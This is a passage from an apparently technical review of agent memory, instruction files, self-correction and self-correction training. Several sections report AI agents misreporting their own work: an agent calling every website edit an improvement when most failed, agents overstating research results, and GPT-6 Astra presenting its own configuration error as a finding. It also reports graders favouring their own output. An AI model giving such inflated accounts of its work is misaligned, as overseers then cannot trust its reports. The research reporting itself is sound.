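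On AppWorld, the average of four completion rates for DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, rose from 42.4% to 59.4% after training on separate tasks with reference answers. The average reached 57.2% when the reflector received only execution feedback, such as whether code ran. GPT-5.1, tested on the easier half of the benchmark, rose from 54.2% to 61.3% without reference answers, and to 65.8% when it continued to update the playbook during the test. In all of these runs, the agent attempted each test task once.

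A separate reflector accounted for only a small part of this gain. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 55.1% without it and with a single pass through the training tasks. Adding the reflector raised the average to 56.8%, and repeated passes raised it to 59.4%. Most of the benefit seems to come from accumulating detailed notes about the apps, regardless of which model call writes them.

Feedback mattered more. On FiNER, which asks a model to label items in financial documents, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's score from 70.7% to 78.3% with reference answers, but only to 71.1% without them. When the playbook changed during the test without reference answers, the score fell to 67.3%. A wrong label produces no error message, so the model could record its mistakes as lessons. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately added harmful reflections, the score was 76.1% with one in every five steps and 66.7% with one at every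 step.

A playbook also adds text to every call. On AppWorld, it raised the input per task from about 172,000 tokens to 366,000. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored, and with GPT-5.1 this discount applied to 91.8% of the input. The cost therefore rises less than the token count, but the model still has to find the relevant information in a longer context.

### What changes between attempts

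All these methods alter the text that the model receives. In the terms used earlier, they change the stored notes in the agent's state.

| Method | What changes | When it changes | Where the new text goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | Up to three lessons about one task | After each failed attempt | The next attempt at the same task |
| ExpeL | A list of rules and a store of successful traces | During training | Every test task |
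| ACE | Playbook entries and their counts | After each training task, or after each task in use | Every later task |
| Instruction file | Lines in a file kept with the code | When a person or an agent edits it | Every session that loads the file |

The loop stays as its developers wrote it, including the tools, turn limit, evaluator and rule for shortening histories. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) goes further than ACE by also revising the skills an agent follows when it builds its context. It reports higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer trial runs. These revisions change how the lessons are made, but the agent that uses them still runs in the same loop.

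The form in the last row of the table is the most common in everyday use. Claude Code reads a file named CLAUDE.md, and many other coding agents read one named AGENTS.md. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports that over 40,000 open-source projects have adopted AGENTS.md. Developers use these files for coding conventions, design decisions, and corrections they don't want to repeat. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises putting any instruction that must be followed into a permission rule, because the model receives CLAUDE.md only as context and the software does not enforce it.

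In the `load` example, Reflexion would probably produce no lesson, because the tests passed at turn 31 and an evaluator that relied on them would score the run as a success. Suppose the user complains a week later and adds "Do not change the arguments of public functions" to the project's main CLAUDE.md. That instruction would survive compaction, because Claude Code rereads the file from disk afterwards. But a restriction that the user mentions only in conversation could still be lost in the next summary. A better lesson would be to copy every such restriction into the file as soon as the user states it. If the model obeyed, this would work around the fault in the harness, but the file would get longer with every task.

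### Instruction files that keep growing

Such files grow quickly. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 public repositories. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, and the median file ended with 39. About two thirds of all removed instructions were deleted in mass rewrites, which cut at least three quarters of a file at once. Outside of these rewrites, each commit added on average 4.7 more instructions than it removed. After a rewrite, the files grew again, faster than before.

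Chakrabarti attributes this to people and agents forgetting why an instruction is there. Adding a line is easy, but deleting one safely requires knowing what would go wrong without it. Testing lines one at a time isn't enough, because two lines may prevent the same mistake, and each will look unnecessary as long as the other remains. Testing every combination of 39 instructions would take about 550 billion trials.

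A short calculation shows why forgetting leads to endless growth. Let $h(a)$ be the chance that someone deletes an instruction when it is $a$ changes old. The chance that it survives to age $a$ is $S(a) = \prod_{k \le a}(1 - h(k))$. If each change adds $A$ instructions, the expected size of the file after $t$ changes is

$$\mathbb{E}|D_t| = A \sum_{a<t} S(a).$$

Now suppose deletion requires remembering the reason, and the chance of remembering it shrinks as $e^{-ba}$. Then $h(a)$ is at most $e^{-ba}$, so its sum over all $a$ is finite. $S(a)$ therefore levels off at some $S_\infty > 0$, and the file keeps growing by about $A S_\infty$ instructions per change. Chakrabarti estimates from the repositories that the chance of remembering halves every 3.1 changes, and that 74.5% of instructions would never be deleted except in a mass rewrite.

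The repository data fit this account but don't prove it. Instructions become less likely to be deleted as they age, whereas deletion should become more likely if they mainly went out of date. Another possibility is that bad instructions disappear early and good ones stay, but Chakrabarti's model of that process fitted the data worse than a constant deletion rate did.

Chakrabarti tested the explanation more directly, using writing tasks with checkable but hidden requirements. One model maintained a set of instructions for a second model that did the writing. The maintainer saw only vague complaints about failed requirements. In one condition, it could attach a comment to each instruction, recording the failure behind it and what had happened since. Later maintainers could read the comments, but the writing model could not. After 51 rounds, the set without comments had 211% more instructions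 than the reference set, while the set with comments had only 1.4% more. The writing model met 44% of the hidden requirements with either set, compared with 22% with no instructions and 86% with the reference set. The learned instructions therefore gave about a third of the improvement that the reference set did.

The growth was worse with more capable maintainers. After 15 rounds without comments, Claude Haiku 4.5 had written 1.7 times as many instructions as the reference set contained, Sonnet 5 had written 3.1 times as many, and Opus 5 had written 6.7 times as many. The share of requirements met differed little, at 41%, 39% and 45%. Comments helped Opus 5 the most, sharply reducing its excess instructions and raising its share of requirements met by 8 percentage points.

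Chakrabarti also adapted ACE to this setting. On a set of coding conventions, the ACE-style maintainer ended with 30% more instructions than the reference and met 28% of the requirements. A plain maintainer with no comments ended with 2% more and met 34%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ACE because its entries are advice that the model may ignore, while every line here was a binding instruction. The test also lasted only six rounds. Still, counting how often an entry helped apparently does not replace recording why it exists.

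Cutting a file without such a record is risky. In a small test on 11 real cases, maintainers' mass rewrites reduced the average file from 111 instructions to 27, and the share of instructions that the agent satisfied fell from 42.1% to 37.5%. When a model pruned the same files with the help of reconstructed comments, it left an average of 92 instructions, and the share reached 44.2%. Few files contain the information that such pruning needs. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study of rule files in which 74% of directives gave no reason.

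An old lesson can also become false. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example "Use print() for progress messages", which is worded as a command but describes the code as it was when the line was written. If the project later adopts a different logging system, the line stays the same. Claude Code introduces the instruction file with a statement that the model must follow its instructions exactly, while the current code reaches the model only as tool output. The agent may then follow the outdated line even with the newer code in its context.

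## Whether a model can find and fix its own errors without outside information

Every critique or written lesson depends on a judgement about what went wrong. In many of the experiments described so far, a source outside the model, such as a test run, a search result or an oracle, supplied part of that judgement. Without such help, the model has only the question and its earlier answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) named revision under these conditions "intrinsic self-correction" and tested whether it works on reasoning problems.

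### The arithmetic of revision

Revision corrects some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. If a model gets a share $a$ of its first answers right, fixes a share $f$ of the wrong ones and breaks a share $b$ of the right ones, its accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)f - ab.$$

A model that starts at 80% accuracy, fixes 30% of its wrong answers and breaks 5% of its right ones gains 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.02, or two percentage points. With the same two rates, a model that starts at 95% loses more than three points, because it has far fewer wrong answers to fix. Accuracy improves only if the fix rate is more than $a/(1-a)$ times the break rate, where $a$ is the starting accuracy. That threshold is 4 times at 80% and 19 times at 95%. CRITIC's maths loop started at 72%, where the threshold is about 2.6 times, and its fix rate of 32% was 8 times its break rate of 4%.

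Both rates depend on two abilities. Detection means telling wrong answers from right ones, and correction means replacing a wrong answer with a right one. Suppose the model changes a wrong answer with probability $d_w$ and a right one with probability $d_r$, and a changed wrong answer becomes right with probability $c$. Then $f = d_w c$. If each question has only one right answer, every change to a right answer breaks it, so $b = d_r$. Revision therefore raises accuracy only if

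$$\frac{d_w}{d_r}\,c > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

If a model scores 80% on a test with four options per question and replaces a wrong answer by guessing among the other three, the new answer has a 1/3 chance of being right. To raise its score by revising, the model must be more than 12 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. A model that is usually right can therefore be fairly good at detecting its errors and still lower its score by revising.

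### Results from 2023 and 2024

Huang and colleagues used three separate prompts to have the model answer a question, review its answer, and answer again using the review. They allowed up to two rounds of review and revision. They tested this on GSM8K (grade-school maths), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge), and HotpotQA without a search tool. The figures below are percentages of correct answers. In the last column, an oracle stopped the loop as soon as an answer was correct.

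| Model and test | First answer | One review | Two reviews | With an oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not tested |
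| Llama-2, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | not tested |

Every score rose with the oracle, but none ended above its starting point without it. Huang and colleagues traced earlier reports of success, including Reflexion's on HotpotQA, to this kind of help. Because the oracle keeps the model from changing right answers, the break rate is zero and even poor corrections raise the score. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a blind guesser who never repeats a rejected option would recover half of the wrong answers in two tries. That would lift GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%. Its actual score with the oracle was 89.7%, so the gain is weak evidence of its ability to correct itself.

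When reviewing its work on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three times in four. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to fix a mistake. In one problem, the model had to calculate the monthly cost of eating two yogurts a day, at four for 5 dollars. It correctly answered 75 dollars, but on review it reported a mistake and changed its answer to a wrong one. In another problem, it noticed that it had accounted for a party's absent guests twice when counting gift bags, and corrected its answer from 18 dollars to 24.

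The review prompt for GPT-3.5 was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", which implies that the answer has problems. Huang and colleagues therefore tried more neutral wording on two other models. Llama-2's accuracy still fell sharply. GPT-4-Turbo scored 91.5% on GSM8K before review and between 88.0% and 91.0% after. It answered only 200 questions, so the smallest drop is a single question. For the stronger models, the results show more clearly that review did not help than that it did harm.

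Two further experiments cast doubt on earlier successes. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model criticise one another's answers before settling on one. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% with a debate using nine responses and 88.2% with a simple majority vote over nine independent responses. The other experiment revisited a Self-Refine task, writing a text that includes 20 to 30 given concepts, on which ChatGPT's coverage had risen from 44% to 67%. The original prompt did not clearly require all the concepts, and the critique was the model's main source for that requirement. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, the first draft covered 81.8% of the concepts, and Self-Refine's revisions lowered coverage to 75.1%.

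The same weaknesses were common in other studies. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed studies published up to May 2024 and asked whether each had started from the best first answer the model could give. Many had not, because they used weak first prompts or allowed a search engine only during revision. Others relied on an oracle. Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which a model, under fair conditions and on general tasks, improved its answers using feedback it had generated through prompting alone. Models could usually revise well when given reliable feedback, so they concluded that the bottleneck was generating that feedback. Large-scale training could also help, and later work has trained models to correct themselves.

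### The same revision task for models and people

People often catch their own mistakes on a second look. To compare models with people, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave five models and paid annotators the same two-pass task. In the first pass, each model or annotator answered from the question alone. In the second, each saw the question again with an earlier answer and its explanation, and could keep or change that answer. The earlier answer was either the reviser's own or from another person or model. The revisers received no other information.

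The first of three tasks was to guess the rating, from 1 to 10, that accompanied each of 908 film reviews. The second, MalAlgoQA, had 709 maths questions, each with a chosen answer that might be wrong, and the model had to pick which of four rationales would lead to that answer. The third, TISER, had 250 questions about the order of events. The table gives first-pass and second-pass results as mean squared error for film ratings, where lower is better, and as the percentage of right answers for the other two tasks.

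| Reviser | Film ratings (error) | MalAlgoQA (%) | TISER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.764 → 1.855 | 75.0 → 74.3 | 45.6 → 46.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.011 → 2.242 | 77.6 → 77.5 | 49.2 → 48.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.594 → 2.058 | 82.9 → 81.5 | 53.6 → 54.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.760 → 2.021 | 80.1 → 78.7 | 52.8 → 52.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.786 → 1.937 | 94.8 → 95.3 | 53.6 → 52.0 |
| People (average) | 2.431 → 1.997 | 83.0 → 88.0 | 38.2 → 40.0 |

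People improved on all three tasks, and no model did. On film ratings and TISER, however, people started well behind every model and had more room to improve. MalAlgoQA is a fairer comparison because people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet started almost level. People gained five points, while Claude lost 1.4. The people were non-expert crowdworkers in India with at least a high-school education, about 10 to 15 per task. They changed their answers less often than the models did, but more of their changes were improvements.

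A model's second answer can differ from its first by chance. Tao and colleagues therefore compared revising with answering afresh, where the model didn't see its first answer, and repeated both procedures ten times. On film ratings, all five models did significantly worse when they revised. On MalAlgoQA, four showed no significant difference and Claude did slightly worse. Tao and colleagues conclude that revision is mostly a new draw from the model's usual range of answers, and that no model gained significantly from it. However, Claude did gain significantly on TISER, scoring 54.8% with revision and 53.0% without. The difference is only four or five questions, but it was consistent enough across runs to remain significant after a correction for the 15 comparisons they made.

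Having people and models revise each other's answers helped to separate the quality of the first answer from that of the revision. People rarely made an answer worse on balance, whoever had written it. On film ratings, the models mostly worsened one another's answers but improved people's, which were less accurate to begin with. Tao and colleagues suggest that a model pulls any answer towards what it would typically write. This helps when the answer is worse than the model's own and hurts when it is as good or better.

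The models could detect some of their errors. On MalAlgoQA they changed wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones, depending on the model. On film ratings the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6. Tao and colleagues take the MalAlgoQA result to mean that models can identify their wrong answers but fail to correct them. Another possible reason accuracy stayed flat is that a model with few wrong answers to fix needs a high ratio to break even. If the models replaced wrong answers no better than by guessing, one that started at 75% accuracy would need a ratio of 9, and one that started at 95% would need 57.

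### Telling the model that it was wrong

Tao and colleagues tested correction separately from detection by using an oracle to tell the model whether its first answer on MalAlgoQA was right, without revealing the right answer. The model then reconsidered answers marked wrong and could either confirm or reconsider those marked right. Since each question has four options, a model that rules out its first choice and guesses among the rest would fix 33.3% of its errors.

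| Model | First answer, % right | Wrong answers fixed with the oracle, % | Gain over revision without the oracle, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 75.0 | 17.1 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.6 | 16.8 | 5.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9 | 37.2 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o | 80.1 | 33.4 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8 | 41.3 | 1.1 |

Only DeepSeek-R1 and Claude did better than guessing, and only slightly. Mistral Large and Llama did about half as well. GPT-4 also fell short of blind guessing in Renze and Guven's experiment. Blind guessing is harder to beat than it sounds, because the questions a model gets wrong often have a plausible wrong option, which the model may choose again.

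The oracle still raised every model's accuracy, largely because it helped the models keep their right answers, of which they retained between 97% and 99.9%. Mistral Large, for example, started with about 75% of its answers right. With the oracle, it fixed 17.1% of its wrong answers, which raised its accuracy by 4.3 points, and broke 2.2% of its right ones, which lowered it by 1.7, for a final accuracy of 77.6%. Without the oracle, revision reduced its accuracy to 74.1%.

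Tao and colleagues found that these failures had different causes on different tasks. On film ratings, the models could barely tell good answers from bad ones. On MalAlgoQA they could, but the weaker models rarely found the right replacement. Repeating the process for up to five passes produced no lasting gains, even when the model was given answers from a different model, and almost all of the change came in the first pass.

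Tao and colleagues also ran two newer models on MalAlgoQA, five times each. GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% on revision, and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%. These losses are small, and here they compared the second answer only with the first, not with a fresh one.

The prompt may explain part of the harm. It presented the earlier answer as another annotator's, asked the model to agree or disagree, and added that agreement was not required. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that this may encourage changes. When they reran the film ratings with a prompt to revise only on finding a specific error, the models changed far fewer answers and lost less accuracy, though they still lost some. The revision rates therefore depend on the prompt. With a more cautious one, models should change fewer correct answers to wrong ones, but they will probably correct fewer errors too.

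### The argument from information

Tao and colleagues explain their results with a general claim that revision cannot reduce uncertainty about the right answer without outside information. Let $X$ be the question together with the model's fixed weights, $Y$ the right answer, and $\hat{Y}_1$ and $\hat{Y}_2$ the model's first and second answers. The entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ measures the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains for someone who knows $X$. The argument has three premises.

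1. The model produces $\hat{Y}_1$ from $X$ and random sampling. To someone who already knows $X$, the first answer therefore adds no information about $Y$, so $H(Y \mid X, \hat{Y}_1) = H(Y \mid X)$.
2. The model produces $\hat{Y}_2$ from $X$, $\hat{Y}_1$ and more random sampling, so the second answer adds no information either: $I(Y; \hat{Y}_2 \mid X, \hat{Y}_1) = 0$.
3. Revision can improve an answer only by adding information about $Y$.

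The first two premises of the argument that intrinsic self-correction cannot work are true almost by definition, since random numbers contain no clues about the answer. The third is false for many problems, because a question can contain all the information needed to answer it and still be hard.

Suppose a model has to find the two prime factors of 8,051. The number determines them completely, so $H(Y \mid X)$ is zero. Finding them by trial division takes 23 attempts, one for each prime up to 83, while checking a proposed answer takes one multiplication. The model first answers 87 × 93, which looks plausible because the last digit is right. It multiplies, gets 8,091, rejects the answer and keeps trying until it reaches 83 × 97. The model corrected its answer by doing more computation, without any outside information.

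This kind of check also makes repeated guessing useful. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the model can recognise a success, five independent attempts give it an 83% chance of finding one. Without a check, the model would have no reliable way to choose among the five.

Premise 3 would also wrongly rule out any gain from working through a problem in writing before answering, since the working adds no information to the question either. The human results are also evidence against the premise, because people revising their own answers received no more outside information than the models did. A lack of information therefore can't by itself explain why the models failed to improve.

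The measurements do not depend on the argument. Tao and colleagues estimate the change in the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right answer, or an equivalent based on squared error for film ratings. They report negative gains on this scale, whereas the quantity in premise 2 can never be negative. Claude's revisions of its film ratings, for example, produced a gain of $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1.594/2.058)$, or about −0.18 bits. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that this restates accuracy and error and is not separate evidence. Their data show that these models did not improve under this prompt, but they do not show that no model could.

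More thinking therefore helps only if a model can check an answer more reliably than it can produce one. Kamoi and colleagues found that this was clearly true only for certain tasks. One is the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24 and simple arithmetic confirms the result. Another is listing politicians born in New York, because the model can check each name separately. They add that many practical tasks lack this property. Judging whether a long argument is sound, for instance, can take as much skill as writing it, and a model that misunderstood the question may misunderstand it again while checking.

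In other cases the information is missing. In the earlier example, the summary dropped the user's ban on changing the public interface, so nothing in the coding agent's context determined whether the new argument to `load` was allowed. Here $H(Y \mid X)$ is greater than zero, and further thought cannot bring it to zero. The agent would have to reread the original request or ask the user.

### Long runs and claims of progress

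Agents that work for days often face this second kind of problem, because whether a change worked depends on events outside their context. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) asked an agent to edit a website to increase sign-ups. After each edit, a simulator calculated the number of sign-ups based on whether the site had a clear call to action, the size of the page, the number of steps and the length of the text. The agent could not reach the simulator, which ran on a separate network.

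Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding whether to keep an edit and held everything else constant. In the first, the harness relied on the agent's own report. In the second, a stronger model read the files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts. In the third, the harness kept an edit only if the simulated sign-ups rose. Each method had three runs of six edits, and the site started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

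| Basis for keeping an edit | Kept edits that did not raise sign-ups | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model's verdict | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator's count | 0%, by design | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent described all 54 of its edits as improvements, but 56% of them were not. In one run, its first three edits raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 by removing steps from the process and adding a clear call to action. It then added social proof, an email field and a customer's testimonial, all standard marketing advice. Each of these lowered the count, which ended at 91, but the agent recorded all six edits as successes.

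The stronger model rejected many of the bad edits but also some good ones. The reported rates correspond to keeping five of the eight edits that raised sign-ups and four of the ten that didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same model made no mistakes on a second task, where success meant meeting five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as an email field and 40 to 80 words of text. The agent's own reports were still unreliable on that task, and half of the edits kept because of them achieved nothing. The stronger model could evidently judge the files well enough, but the files did not contain the simulated visitors' preferences.

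Very little outside information was enough. In another variant, the agent saw only whether the harness had kept the edit, not the sign-up figures. The final count averaged 110.0, close to the 113.0 with full figures. As with Tao and colleagues' oracle, most of the benefit came from knowing which changes to keep.

The experiment is a small pilot with one agent model, and the size of the effect depends on a simulator that Park and Choi designed. The simulator rewarded removing email verification without accounting for the unverified accounts this would let in, which was why the stronger model had sensibly rejected the change. The agent's reports are also a weak test of self-critique, because the harness kept an edit if the agent had changed a file and explained why, and did not require the agent to look for faults in its work. Park and Choi also describe a real web service whose agent accepted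 all 57 work cycles it evaluated over about six weeks, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat. That case closely resembles the experiment, though it had no control group.

### How current models judge their own work

Much of the evidence on intrinsic self-correction comes from models that developers have since replaced. Huang and colleagues tested models from 2023, and the survey by Kamoi and colleagues stops in May 2024. Tao and colleagues ran their main experiments on models from 2024 and early 2025, and used the two GPT-5 models as a later check. Their figures for how often models fix and break answers should not be applied to GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. But the arithmetic applies to any model, and so does the limit on what a model can work out from a context that lacks the necessary facts.

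Evidence on the newest models is less direct. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave those two models and four others tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Even the best models' work therefore still has faults to find, but the result doesn't show how often the models would fix or break an answer on a second look.

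A model's bias towards its own output can make it harder to find such faults, and greater capability may not remove the bias. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that more advanced ones did not favour their own output less, and sometimes favoured it more. An agent with this bias could reject a good revision or stop too early, even if it could produce something better. In a different test, described in *The Quiet Bundling*, Claude gave about the same grades to code labelled as its own and code labelled as the work of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and preferred code labelled as human to both. The results are compatible because the second test varied only the label. A model may still favour its own work when no label identifies it, because the work reflects the same assumptions that the model uses to judge it.

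Agents are overconfident in research tasks too. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could discover a new training technique as good as one devised by human researchers. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, and the article's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a more specific case from an earlier round of Epoch AI's staff tasks. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra evaluated other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, though a rerun with a higher limit would have revealed that its own setting was at fault.

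## Training models to correct themselves

Prompting a model for a better second answer does not penalize it when that answer is worse, but training can. A developer can have a model answer twice, check both answers, and adjust the weights to favour runs in which the second answer improves on the first. A cautious prompt tends to make the model spoil fewer correct answers but also fix fewer wrong ones, whereas training could in principle improve both rates.

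*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) introduced SCoRe, the best-known system of this kind. After its first answer, the model receives a fixed instruction that there might be an error and that it should correct any it finds. An answer checker scores both answers during training but is not used afterwards, so SCoRe is a fair test of intrinsic self-correction.

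### Why imitating corrections failed

Kumar and colleagues first tried supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights to make a set of example texts more likely. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answer competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset twice each. In one version, adapted from STaR, they kept only the cases where the second answer fixed a wrong first one. In another, Pair-SFT, they paired wrong answers with right answers to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right. The last two columns below are shares of all problems.

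| Training | First answer, % right | Second answer, % right | Fixed, % | Broken, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

The STaR model changed even more right answers to wrong ones than the untrained model did, probably because every training example showed a changed answer. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed right prevented most of this damage but also halved the number of wrong answers the model corrected. In Pair-SFT, the same addition taught the model never to change the outcome.

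Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. One is distribution shift. The training examples contain the old model's mistakes, but the trained model makes different ones. During training, the Pair-SFT model became better at correcting a fixed set of the old model's answers and worse at correcting its own. The other cause is behaviour collapse, in which the model learns to give the best first answer it can and then repeat it.

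Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts removes the mismatch between the mistakes in the training data and those the model makes, but it does not stop the model from learning to simply repeat its first answer. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded correct second answers, both first and second answers became more accurate, but the gap between them did not widen. On the training problems, a model gets the same reward for answering correctly and repeating itself as for correcting a mistake.

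### SCoRe's two stages and its bonus

Stage I trains the second answer while holding the first one still. Let $r(y)$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original model. The main objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(y_2) - \beta_2\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big],$$

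where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's first answers have moved from the original model's. With this penalty, the model can't raise its reward much by answering better the first time, so it has to learn to revise.

Stage II rewards both answers and adds a bonus of $\alpha\,(r(y_2) - r(y_1))$ to the second. Ignoring the penalties, the total reward is 2 if both answers are right, $1+\alpha$ if the model corrects a wrong answer, $1-\alpha$ if it changes a right answer to a wrong one, and 0 if both are wrong. Kumar and colleagues recommend an $\alpha$ above 1, which makes the reward for correcting a wrong answer higher than the reward for two right answers. This could train the model to give wrong first answers, but there is no sign that it did. First-answer accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

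Removing Stage I reduced the second answer's gain over the first from 4.4 points to 2.2, and removing the bonus reduced it to 2.6. Each difference amounts to only about ten problems out of 500. Later work uses similar designs. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains a model to write code that reproduces a chart. Its training begins with varied second attempts that all follow the same first attempt, and can add a reward for improving on that first attempt. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) also trains in two phases, because a model that is weak at both judging and repairing a step gets noisy signals when it learns both skills together.

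### What the SCoRe gains consist of

The reported gains of 15.6 points on MATH and 9.1 on HumanEval, a set of short Python functions, are changes in the difference in accuracy between the model's first and second answers. Before SCoRe training, the model's second answers on MATH were 11.2 points less accurate than its first. Afterward, they were 4.4 points more accurate. Of the 15.6-point gain, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. On HumanEval, after training on the separate MBPP problems, most of the gain came from fixing more wrong answers, which rose from 7.9% to 15.2% of problems.

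As calculated earlier, revision raises the accuracy of a model that starts at 60% accuracy only if the model corrects wrong answers at more than 1.5 times the rate at which it changes right answers to wrong ones. On MATH, the model trained with SCoRe corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers and changed 2.3% of its right answers to wrong ones, a ratio of about six. Without SCoRe training, the model corrected about 10% of its wrong answers and changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones.

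Users care more about whether the final answer is right than about how much it improved on the first attempt. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers reached 61.8% on MATH, while SCoRe reached 64.4% after two attempts, so self-correction added 2.6 points for twice the model calls. With 32 answers in total, voting over independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, and using some of them for corrections raised it by 10.5.

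### Learning from explanations of past attempts

*Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes ROFT, a method that repeats four steps to train a coding agent to explain its attempts without directly training it on the attempts themselves.

1. The agent attempts a coding task.
2. The same model receives the task, a shortened record of the run, the final code changes and the test results, and writes four short explanations. Each should name an important assumption or decision, the evidence for or against it, any correction, and when the lesson applies.
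3. Fine-tuning makes the words of the explanations more likely. Everything else serves only as context.
4. The updated model attempts more tasks.

Reflexion added its lessons to the agent's context for the next attempt. A ROFT agent gets no stored lessons and takes no extra reflection step, so anything it has learned must be in the weights.

In one example, a Python library crashed when a user's database model had a column called `session`, because an internal function had an argument of the same name. The agent renamed the argument in one function, missed it in another, and failed a test. The explanation identifies the missed function and recommends watching for clashes between internal names and users' column names. Fine-tuning trains the model to produce this diagnosis and not to repeat the incomplete repair.

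Light and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 767 tasks and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that require fixing real software. They compared ROFT with several alternatives, including GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that reinforces attempts that score higher than others at the same task.

| Training method | What the model learns to produce | Tasks solved, % |
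|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.2 |
| ERL | Reflections and the retries that succeeded after them | 45.6 |
| CFT | Critiques written by a separate teacher model | 46.0 |
| SCFT | Its own critiques and successful revisions | 46.8 |
| SSD | Its own attempts, right or wrong | 47.0 |
| GRPO | Attempts that score above average | 48.0 |
| ROFT | Explanations of its own attempts | 49.2 |

On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 731 tasks, ROFT solved 29.0% and GRPO 25.3%, compared with 23.9% for the untrained model. (The paper's abstract gives 26.8% for ROFT, but its count of 212 solved tasks matches 29.0%.) ROFT also trained faster, reaching 49.0% on Verified in 1.29 hours, while GRPO took 8.30 hours to reach 48.0%. With a 9-billion-parameter model, ROFT scored 58.8% and GRPO 55.8%.

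ROFT's lead over GRPO on Verified is six tasks, which a repeat evaluation could erase. The comparison with SSD is more informative, because training the model to imitate its own attempts, whether or not they worked, produced a gain of 2.8 points, compared with 5.0 for ROFT. Over half of ROFT's gain might therefore come from practice on text about such tasks, regardless of what the explanations contain. The weak result for ERL may also depend on how Light and colleagues adapted it, since *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which introduced the method, reports large gains on two puzzle games and smaller ones on HotpotQA.

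There is better evidence that the content of the explanations matters. When the agent was asked how it could have solved the task faster, its later attempts used 11.7% fewer tokens, although training did not penalise length. A smaller share of training attempts also succeeded, 58.4% compared with 61.6%.

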